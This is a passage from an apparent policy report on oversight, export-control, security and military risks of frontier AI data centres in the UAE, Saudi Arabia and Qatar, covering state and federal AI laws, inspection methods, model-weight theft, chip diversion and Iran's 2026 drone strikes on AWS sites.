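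Evidence about how officials reached that decision would be more useful. In an August letter, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cites a *Politico* report that career staff at the Commerce Department warned against the change and that the White House went ahead. She adds that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. Both facts show that the decision was unusual but not why the White House made it, and governments often overrule their staff to reward an ally.

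Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies would gain access to G42's chips. She also asked whether other departments had objected. As a member of the minority, she could not force him to answer. She and another Democratic senator, Andy Kim, had asked the Treasury in February whether CFIUS should examine the World Liberty stake, which was not passive because it was 49 percent and came with board seats.

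American law offers no quick way to settle the matter. Prosecutors in a bribery case have to prove a corrupt exchange. The Constitution's foreign emoluments clause requires less proof, because it forbids federal officials to accept payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent, whether or not the state gets anything in return. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels invoked the clause during his first term, but the Supreme Court ended them in 2021, after he left office, without deciding what the clause covers. A court would also have to decide whether a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon counts as a foreign state when it buys shares.

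The payments could weaken oversight even if nobody made a bargain. A BIS official who finds a fault in G42's customer records has to consider that the company's chairman is linked to a large stake in the president's family business, and that the White House has reportedly already overruled BIS's parent department once on the UAE. The official may report the fault anyway. But the case for American control depends on the United States using its power when a host country breaks the rules, and the World Liberty purchase gives the officials who would enforce those rules a reason to doubt that their superiors will support them.

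## What regulators, evaluators and the public can see in a Gulf cluster

California's government, the European Commission, independent testers and local residents, as well as export officials, have reasons to ask what happens inside a Gulf cluster. Under international law, a government can usually make rules for its own companies wherever they operate, but its officers cannot enforce those rules on foreign soil without the host state's consent. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. California can therefore fine OpenAI over a model the company trains in Abu Dhabi, but it can't send an investigator onto the campus unless the UAE agrees.

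### Duties that follow the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition does not depend on where the training happens, so a developer that does business in California has the same duties whether its chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

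California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world.

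FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or an injury. If somebody in Abu Dhabi secretly copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California. A federal draft from June 2026 dropped the actual-harm requirement.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on this point. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must protect the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model", which would include a data hall in Abu Dhabi. Most of the large American developers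 have signed the code of practice, under which they should report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it.

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and restrict its sale in Europe. But the EU AI Act gives it no right to enter a data centre abroad, so it would have to judge the security of the Abu Dhabi site from the developer's description.

Outside testers have less need to travel, because they can test a model over the internet or, if they need deeper access, at the developer's offices. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such tests would be no harder if xAI moved its training to Saudi Arabia.

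These laws are much weaker against a Gulf developer. Suppose G42 trained a frontier model on its own chips and offered it only to Emirati ministries. It would not be selling the model in Europe, and California would struggle to show that its law applied. The most demanding rules therefore cover the American tenants, whom outsiders can already question at home, but may miss the state-owned companies, which are more worrying according to rentier theory.

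### Whether the new federal proposals would reach training abroad

The United States had no binding federal law on frontier models in early December 2026, though Congress had three serious bills before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

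The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to regulate training. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Officials could also make a developer "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its models. Chips are an obvious input, so such a limit could cover a developer's computing in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas.

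An American court might not read it that way. Courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The government could reply that it was regulating decisions OpenAI makes in San Francisco, and it would probably win, because the company's managers decide there how large a training run should be. The argument would be much harder to make against G42. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that covers training abroad.

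The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, wherever the model was trained. But a company could train a model in Abu Dhabi and use it internally for months before it had to ask for approval.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presented the July version as a framework for both the development and the deployment of advanced AI. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would let the government suspend either one. The revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for testing. An order to suspend development could reach a training run abroad through the company's headquarters, as a limit under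 the SAFE AI Act could.

Dario Amodei's proposals would also work through the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The evaluators would have access like an employee's. This would help with foreign sites, because a developer's engineers normally follow a training run from their desks, wherever the chips are. An evaluator in San Francisco could see the same charts and logs.

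Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Such an auditor could ask a developer about its Gulf sites, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

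None of the bills is close to taking full effect. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the prospects for legislation could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but that the White House may resist. The SAFE AI Act's power to issue emergency stop orders would begin almost immediately after the act passed. Most of its other measures would start 18 months after passage, when the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi may well be running.

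### What somebody has to check on site

Reading a developer's logs shows what the developer's own software recorded. It doesn't show whether the landlord or another tenant is running something else in the next hall. That requires access to the building, and access at the right time, because a large cluster can finish a training run quickly:

days needed = operations in the run / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × 86,400)

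Nvidia's current large chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 10^15. With roughly 64,000 chips, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could reach California's threshold in about 18 days and the European one in about two. A full gigawatt could reach California's in less than four days. An inspector who came once a year would almost certainly miss the run and have to rely on records.

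In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make such records trustworthy. During training, each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep the training data and regular copies of the model. An inspector could later pick one of those copies, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matched the next copy. The fingerprints on the chips would have to match too, so a developer could not easily fake records that made a dangerous run look harmless.

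The inspector wouldn't need to examine every rack. If a fraction f of the racks had been doing undeclared work, and the inspector picked n racks at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the racks were involved, an inspector who checked 60 would catch the operator about 95 percent of the time. That is a modest amount of work, since the first 200 megawatts would have about 900 racks. But the method needs chips that can store such fingerprints securely, a complete list of the chips on the site, and a host that lets the inspector choose the racks. Chips with this kind of secure storage are not yet standard.

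| What an overseer wants to do | Is it possible from outside the Gulf? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test a finished model | Yes | The developer must disclose the model |
| Follow a tenant's training run | Yes, through the developer's systems | The logs cover only that tenant's work |
| Order an American developer to stop | Yes, if a law allows it | The developer must obey |
| Check for undeclared training | Only partly | Needs entry, a full list of chips and secure records |
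| Interview a technician employed by the host's company | Only if the technician is willing | Emirati, Saudi or Qatari law applies to the technician |
| Seize a server | No | The host's police would have to do it |

An American developer could stop a run remotely within minutes. If it refused to, a US judge could fine it or order its executives to act. At a site in Texas, federal officers could also enter with a warrant and turn off the machines. In Abu Dhabi, they would have to ask the Emirati government, which could act very quickly if it wanted to.

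A regulator could get around part of this problem by forbidding American companies to train frontier models at any site whose lease does not allow independent inspectors, rather than demanding entry from the UAE. Inspection would then be a commercial term that G42 accepts to keep a tenant. The UAE could still refuse an inspector a visa, but the developer would have to report the refusal and might have to move its work.

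The UAE has accepted intrusive inspection before, for nuclear power. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two activities most useful for making a bomb. A year later it brought into force an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at short notice. Saudi Arabia also wants reactors but for years refused to rule out enrichment, so oil income alone doesn't decide whether a state accepts such limits. The Emirati decision fits the narrower version of Prediction 2, since the UAE needed foreign reactors.

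No comparable agency exists for AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify compliance with AI rules. None of the three Gulf states was among the ten founding members of the international network of such institutes in 2024.

### Records held by American companies

Investigators can get access to documents more easily than to machines. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires companies that provide communications or computing services to hand over data in response to a valid legal order, even if the data is "outside of the United States". *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that this covers logs of users' questions to an AI model, if an American company holds them. An American judge can therefore order such a company to hand over a Saudi ministry's data even if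 it is stored in a data centre in Riyadh.

In the article's examples, the questions recorded in such logs would expose a national oil company's production forecasts and trading plans, or show which emergencies a ministry was preparing for. American investigators could in principle learn more from these logs about a Gulf government's plans than its own citizens can. According to the article, no Gulf state has publicly identified this as a risk.

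If Gulf governments become more worried about the CLOUD Act, they will have a reason to run sensitive work on chips that a local company owns and operates. That would protect their secrets but also hide the work from American courts. G42's plan to become an American company could have the opposite effect, because the Act would then apply to G42 more clearly. However, the Act is for investigating crimes and doesn't let a safety regulator inspect a company's logs as a routine check.

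### Data law and AI regulators in the three states

All three governments have strategies and ethical principles for AI, but few binding rules. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) reviews the national strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and related policies up to January 2025, and calls the approach "soft regulation". It warns that this may lead to "ethicswashing", in which a government announces principles that nobody can enforce. All six states had endorsed UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

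The study compares documents, so it shows less about what officials do. The description also no longer distinguishes the Gulf very clearly from Washington, which has relied heavily on voluntary agreements too. One difference is that American states can legislate against the federal government's wishes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI, yet three states have passed such laws.

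Data protection is the main area in which the Gulf states do have binding law, and the state is largely exempt from it:

- The UAE's 2021 law does not apply to government data, to government authorities that process personal data, or to data held by the security services and courts.
- Saudi Arabia's law, fully in force since 2024, covers public bodies but lets them collect and share data without consent for security purposes.
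- Qatar's 2016 law allows authorities to set aside several of its protections for national security or to prevent crime.

Encrypting its data and keeping the keys abroad protects a tenant more than any of these laws. The United States also gives its intelligence agencies broad access to foreigners' data, but a company that receives an American order can challenge it in court. Yahoo did so in 2008 and lost, and the court later published its decision. An Emirati company that received a similar demand from the security services would have no comparable court, independent of the ruler, in which to challenge it.

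None of the three states is known to have a body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities independently of the government's own AI companies. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority both promotes AI and enforces the data law. It reports to the prime minister, who is also the crown prince and the chairman of Humain. In Abu Dhabi, the council that oversees AI policy has the same chairman as G42. In Qatar, a national cybersecurity agency enforces the data law.

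G42 voluntarily signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models the next year. Like American developers before SB 53, it decides for itself whether it has kept its promises.

### Digital embassies

The Emirati and Saudi plans for digital embassies, where a foreign country's law governs the data, follow earlier examples. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg to keep a copy of its government records that would survive an invasion. A 2017 treaty protects the premises much like those of an ordinary embassy. Bahrain adapted the idea for business with a 2018 law that lets foreign customers of its cloud data centres keep their data under their home country's law.

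Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a more ambitious draft, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. Under the draft, a foreign government could run its own data centre in the kingdom, an operator could host one under an agreement with that government, or a cloud company could offer space in which a chosen country's law applies to customers' content. CSIS sees the Saudi and Emirati proposals partly as a way for foreign companies to deploy AI while avoiding tedious regulation.

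The protection could be useful to a tenant worried about Saudi police, especially with a treaty behind it, but its benefit to oversight is less clear. If American law applied to a data hall in Riyadh, an American court order about the data should be easier to carry out there. But a company could also choose a country with weak rules, and Saudi regulators would then have less authority to intervene if the company misused a model. Third parties gain nothing either way, since a British evaluator has no more right to enter an American digital embassy in Riyadh than an American company's offices there.

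A digital embassy also concerns data more than machines. An agreement can settle whose courts decide a dispute over customer records without saying who may inspect the chips or examine how the power is used. If Washington wanted a digital embassy to help with AI oversight, it would have to negotiate those rights separately.

### What residents can find out

International rankings put the three states well below the United States on political freedom, but they differ on the press.

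| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom rank among 180 countries, Reporters Without Borders, 2025 | 164 | 162 | 79 | 57 |
| Political rights and civil liberties out of 100, Freedom House, 2025 | 18 | 9 | 25 | 84 |

Qatar depends more on oil and gas revenue than Saudi Arabia or the UAE, yet it ranks far above both for press freedom. This fits poorly with a simple version of rentier theory. Part of the explanation may be Al Jazeera, Qatar's state-funded broadcaster, which reports aggressively on other governments and much less on its own. The ranking probably overstates how open Qatar is to someone seeking information about a data centre in Doha.

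The countries rank differently on budget transparency. The Open Budget Survey scores governments out of 100 on how much budget information they publish, and treats 61 as enough for informed public debate. In the 2021 round, Saudi Arabia scored a little over 20 and Qatar close to zero, compared with nearly 70 for the United States. The survey did not cover the UAE. A Qatari who wanted to know how much public money had gone into Qai would have very little published budget information to work with. Qatar passed an access-to-information law in 2022, but it has broad exceptions.

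A 2021 UAE law sets a prison sentence of at least one year for spreading false news online, including news that contradicts official announcements, and at least two years during a crisis. A journalist would therefore be taking a serious risk by reporting that a drone had damaged a data centre if the government had denied it.

Courts have punished critics severely. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati engineer who wrote about human rights, received a ten-year sentence in 2018 for posts that the court said insulted the state, and 15 more years in a mass trial in 2024. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with almost no followers, to death for posts and videos, though after an appeal another court reduced the sentence to 30 years. Neither man was writing about AI, but a resident who wondered how the police use Falcon Eye would know about such cases and could reasonably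 decide not to ask.

### Staff who might report a problem

Most of the technicians at a Gulf data centre will probably be foreigners, and Prediction 1 was that their dependence on an employer would keep them quiet. The rules tying foreign workers to their employers have loosened since Beblawi described them. In 2020, Qatar largely ended the requirement that workers get their employer's permission to change jobs. The UAE offers well-paid specialists ten-year "golden" visas that do not depend on one employer, and gives some other skilled workers up to 180 days to find a new job.

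An engineer in Virginia on an H-1B visa, the usual American permit for skilled foreign workers, can typically stay only 60 days after losing a job. So visa dependence alone can't explain why a Gulf site would be more secretive than an American one.

The risk of prison is a better explanation. Malcolm Bidali, a Kenyan security guard in Qatar, wrote anonymously about the living conditions of migrant workers. The authorities detained him in May 2021, kept him in solitary confinement for about a month and later fined him 25,000 riyals (about $6,900) for publishing false news. In the United States, an employer might fire a guard for writing such articles, and might sue him if he had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the government would have great difficulty prosecuting him.

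Gulf law protects some people who report wrongdoing. Saudi Arabia passed a law in 2024 to protect informants and witnesses, and Abu Dhabi's international financial centre has its own whistleblower rules. These protections mainly help people who complain to the authorities or to their employer, and offer little to a technician whose complaint is about the authorities.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they work for a frontier developer and their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It doesn't cover a cooling engineer at Khazna, who works for the landlord. Even an OpenAI employee based permanently in Abu Dhabi might struggle to use it, since Californian courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to work done elsewhere. A developer could offer more protection by contract, for example by giving every worker on the site a confidential line to its own security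 team and promising to help anyone who had to leave the country.

### How much of the secrecy comes from the host

Some of what outsiders cannot see in the Gulf is also hidden in America, and not only by confidentiality agreements. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, the local government sued to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The federal administration has not published its rules for frontier models, which frustrates smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

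The Dalles gave up its lawsuit in 2022 and released figures showing that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. In Tucson, Arizona, officials had signed confidentiality agreements about a large project that Amazon was expected to use. After residents learned the details and protested, the city council voted unanimously against it in August 2025. In Abu Dhabi, a newspaper could not force the release of such figures through the courts, and no elected council could refuse the campus.

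But people in Oregon couldn't learn from Google's water figures what its models could do. American disclosure rules mostly concern land, water, power and tax breaks, so they would not help a Texas resident find out whether Stargate's operators protect model weights properly. For that, the public in both places depends on the developer and on whatever California and the European Union require it to publish.

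The host therefore makes only a modest difference to what the public knows about an American tenant's models, but a large difference to what anyone can learn about the state's own chips. If an American police force rented a thousand chips to analyse camera footage, a city council might have to approve the contract, a defendant could challenge the evidence and a reporter could request the invoices. If Abu Dhabi's police did the same with chips from G42, the public would probably find out only if the police announced it.

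## Theft, diversion and military attack

Thieves could steal a model from a Gulf cluster, or a drone could damage its equipment. Chinese companies that Washington wanted to exclude could also end up using the chips, even if nothing goes missing or breaks. Oil politics contributes much more to some of these dangers than to others.

### Five security levels for model weights

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should be able to stop.

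| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
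| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company has to defend against many kinds of attack at once to reach a given security level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the RAND report, counts 38. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres at that level. It gives builders a specific target, but does not show that any site meets it.

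Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, as a speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals but not a determined state. It cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Such access lets people use a model but does not give them its weights, so the breach is better evidence of loose access controls than of weak protection for the weights.

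If the SL3 estimate is right, a capable intelligence service could probably steal model weights from a data centre in Texas too, so putting data centres in the Gulf would add to an existing weakness.

Location matters even less for the know-how behind the models. RAND explains in a follow-up report that research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company can't lock them in one building as it can with weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had worked in California, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

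### What physical access changes

A thief working over a network has to send the weights out through it:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / line speed in bits per second

Transferring two terabytes of weights over a line of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than 18 days, which would give its security team time to notice, but a site with many users needs a faster line. The limit also wouldn't stop somebody who can carry storage drives out of the building.

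Encryption makes stolen drives useless without the keys, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Newer AI chips can protect data while using it, but academic researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated several protections of this type, and chipmakers often exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

A foreign spy service would have to get an agent into the data hall. The host country's own service can order the building's owner to let it in, and it has authority over the technicians' visas, the cameras and the cables that leave the site. RAND's security levels are an incomplete guide to a Gulf cluster, because a site that could resist a skilled Chinese attack over the internet might not resist a much less skilled attempt by the Emirati service to gain physical access.

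The UAE has also been able to buy expertise in breaking into computers. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US charges over hacking work they had done for an Emirati company, though the case did not involve a data-centre tenant.

Before most of the Gulf deals, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told the newsletter Transformer that developers should expect model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. Their argument applies to Norway or Japan as well as to Abu Dhabi. Some of this risk depends on alliances, because close intelligence cooperation with the host country would reduce it.

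Rentier politics affects the remedies for an intrusion more than a government's ability to carry one out. Any government can force its way into a data center, but in many democracies a company can sue and a parliament can investigate the agency responsible. Neither remedy is realistic in the three petrostates. Rentier theory is much less useful for judging whether a government would want to steal a model. A government that depends on American chips would take an enormous risk by copying an American model, and it might be content to rent the model legally. A developer that is still worried could keep its newest weights out of the region and serve Gulf customers with older models, though this would disappoint customers who want the best ones.

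### What Americans have alleged about G42

A Gulf company could help China by shipping chips on or by letting a forbidden user log in from abroad. Pilz pointed out that it could also train a model itself and send China the finished weights. Export officials could easily miss such a transfer.

Most American suspicion has fallen on G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting the company. His letter alleged that Peng Xiao was connected to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported the Chinese military. The letter called for an investigation rather than reporting the findings of one.

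In July 2026, when BIS made it easier to sell chips to the UAE, Senator Warren called on the officials responsible to explain themselves to the Senate Banking Committee. She cited reported concerns that sensitive technology would reach China, according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*.

G42 has repeatedly denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry. Besides giving up Chinese suppliers, it promised not to do business with any company on the US export-control list, Transformer reported. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, welcomed the July rule as recognition of decades of dependable cooperation.

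These accusations mostly concern G42's relationships, and public evidence about those is a poor guide to whether a particular chip or login reached China. A company may have had close Chinese partners for ordinary commercial reasons, and it may still have a disguised Chinese customer after dropping them.

A guilty plea in the United States has established that chips have been smuggled on a large scale, and that smuggling can start inside the country. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, with China among the destinations. The same year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

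### McGuire's objection to the July rule

On the day BIS released the rule, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy under Trump and Biden, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" and that sales there would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States.

The first objection applies even if G42 is honest. Because the rule sets no cap, the number of chips could grow faster than BIS's ability to watch them. Even a small share of a large site is also a lot of computing. If a disguised customer rented 5 percent of the first 64,000 chips at Stargate UAE, it would have 3,200 chips. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, those chips would perform about 10^26 operations in a year, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

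His second objection, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had made a year earlier, applies mainly to chips that G42 or an Emirati ministry buys for itself, because OpenAI can serve its American customers from Abu Dhabi. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, praised the decision and called the UAE an exceptional ally, but G42 has been his company's main customer.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad

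Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to its office in Dubai. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

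A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied to companies that were based, or had an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owner.

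It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies abroad bought during the year of confusion, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing equipment they already had, "until further notice". Chinese owners may therefore be using some chips outside China with BIS's knowledge, and counting those chips as smuggled would be a mistake.

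Under the guidance, a Chinese company can't simply open a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi and order Nvidia's best chips without a licence. But the guidance applies to hardware sales, so the obvious alternative is to rent chips from a company that can import them freely. The UAE has had several such companies since July.

Oil rents explain little of this diversion. Smugglers want busy ports, free-trade zones and easy company registration, which is why Singapore and Malaysia appear in these cases although neither is a rentier state. Dubai became a trading centre partly because it has far less oil than Abu Dhabi. China's purchases of Gulf oil give the three governments a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but any big customer would give them the same reason. Rentier politics matters most if the ruler's company is diverting the chips, because then nobody in the country is likely to expose it.

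### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Three large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and several payment firms had service disruptions.

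Amazon had designed the region to survive accidents. It divides each cloud region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of two failing in the same month would be about 0.03 percent. Failures are not independent when an enemy chooses the targets. Two of the three Emirati zones went down together, leaving too little capacity for customers who had planned to switch to another zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers were responsible for keeping their own copies further away.

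Recovery took much longer than a normal outage. AWS warned on 3 March that it would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April the company expected recovery to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE.

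In mid-September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then the damage in Bahrain extended to several zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups, and Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

In a military attack, a frontier developer would probably lose computing capacity more than data, because it can store copies of its weights in several countries. Losing a site for six months would still be serious, since AI chips are useful for only a few years.

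### Why Iran chose data centres

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. AWS declined to comment on the claim. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the campaign. But he adds that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. Many analysts believe this was the first deliberate air attack on data centres. Soliman notes that both sides in Ukraine had already treated such sites as targets, so the attack may be new mainly because it hit a large American cloud company.

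Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the Gulf states became targets because they chose American technology over Chinese and Washington then used the infrastructure in its war. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on a list of Iranian targets. The argument is slightly overstated, since Iran also hit places with no role in American computing, including a resort in Dubai. Iran would probably still have attacked Gulf states that hosted American air bases, even if their data centres had been built with Huawei technology.

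Alliances and geography explain Iran's attacks much better than rentier politics does. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that CSIS counted 29 technology sites on Iran's expanded target list, some of them in Israel. *Iran and US launch New Missile Attacks* (Alashray, Elwelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran fired missiles in July at an air base in Jordan used by American forces. Neither Israel nor Jordan is an oil-funded autocracy, since Israel holds competitive elections and Jordan has almost no oil.

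### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new building plans

On 3 April an Iranian general released a video that threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Small Wars Journal reports that Iran threatened to strike if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as Trump had said it might. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, according to The Straits Times. A nearby base can bring air defences, but it also gives an enemy a second reason to attack the area.

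Ordinary data-centre security consists of fences, guards and cameras, which do not stop drones. An attacker can also shut down a site without reaching the chips, by disabling its cooling. The UAE is therefore considering blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, electronic jamming, interceptors and underground halls. Officials have discussed building inside mountains to protect the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

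Soliman is optimistic about air defence. He cites figures showing that Iran launched 5,208 drones up to 6 May and that 253 of them, or about 5 percent, got through. He concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". A 95 percent success rate is good protection for a country, but less so for a single fragile site. If each drone has the same independent chance of getting through:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95^n

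Here n is the number of drones aimed at the site. With ten drones the chance is about 40 percent, and with 20 it is about 64 percent. If a dedicated defence at the site stopped four-fifths of the drones that got past the national one, the chance with 20 drones would fall to about 18 percent. The calculation simplifies real attacks, but it shows why Soliman treats dedicated defences as a serious option alongside a stronger national system.

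Spreading the campus over several sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but this suits inference better than training, which needs its chips close together. Protection could also make oversight harder. Satellites can photograph a campus in the desert but not a hall inside a mountain, and a government with air defences around a data centre has a plausible military reason to turn visitors away.

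### Delays and insurance

The war damaged buildings and also delayed construction. First Iran and then the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which held up deliveries of hardware, according to DW. Heavy equipment such as transformers and cooling units was probably delayed more than chips, which are valuable enough to send by air when airports are open.

The clearest public evidence on insurance also comes from shipping. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reported that in late June premiums for war cover in the strait were still near record highs, and large American insurers were backing a $40 billion US reinsurance scheme. Those prices do not apply directly to buildings on land. But ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war, so the owner of a data centre has to buy separate cover or bear any war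 losses.

On a gigawatt site costing $44 billion, each percentage point of annual insurance premium would add $440 million, more than the yearly electricity bill at Saudi prices. A private owner's lenders would probably insist on insurance, but a state with a large sovereign fund can go without it. Oil wealth therefore allows a government to keep building where private investors might stop, which leaves more computing exposed to further attacks.

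### The same risks in Texas and northern Norway

Norway is a useful comparison because it is an oil-producing democracy allied with the United States. The companies Aker and Nscale planned a 230-megawatt AI data centre near Narvik, in the far north. The ratings below are rough judgements for large sites run by competent operators.

| Risk | Texas | Northern Norway | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
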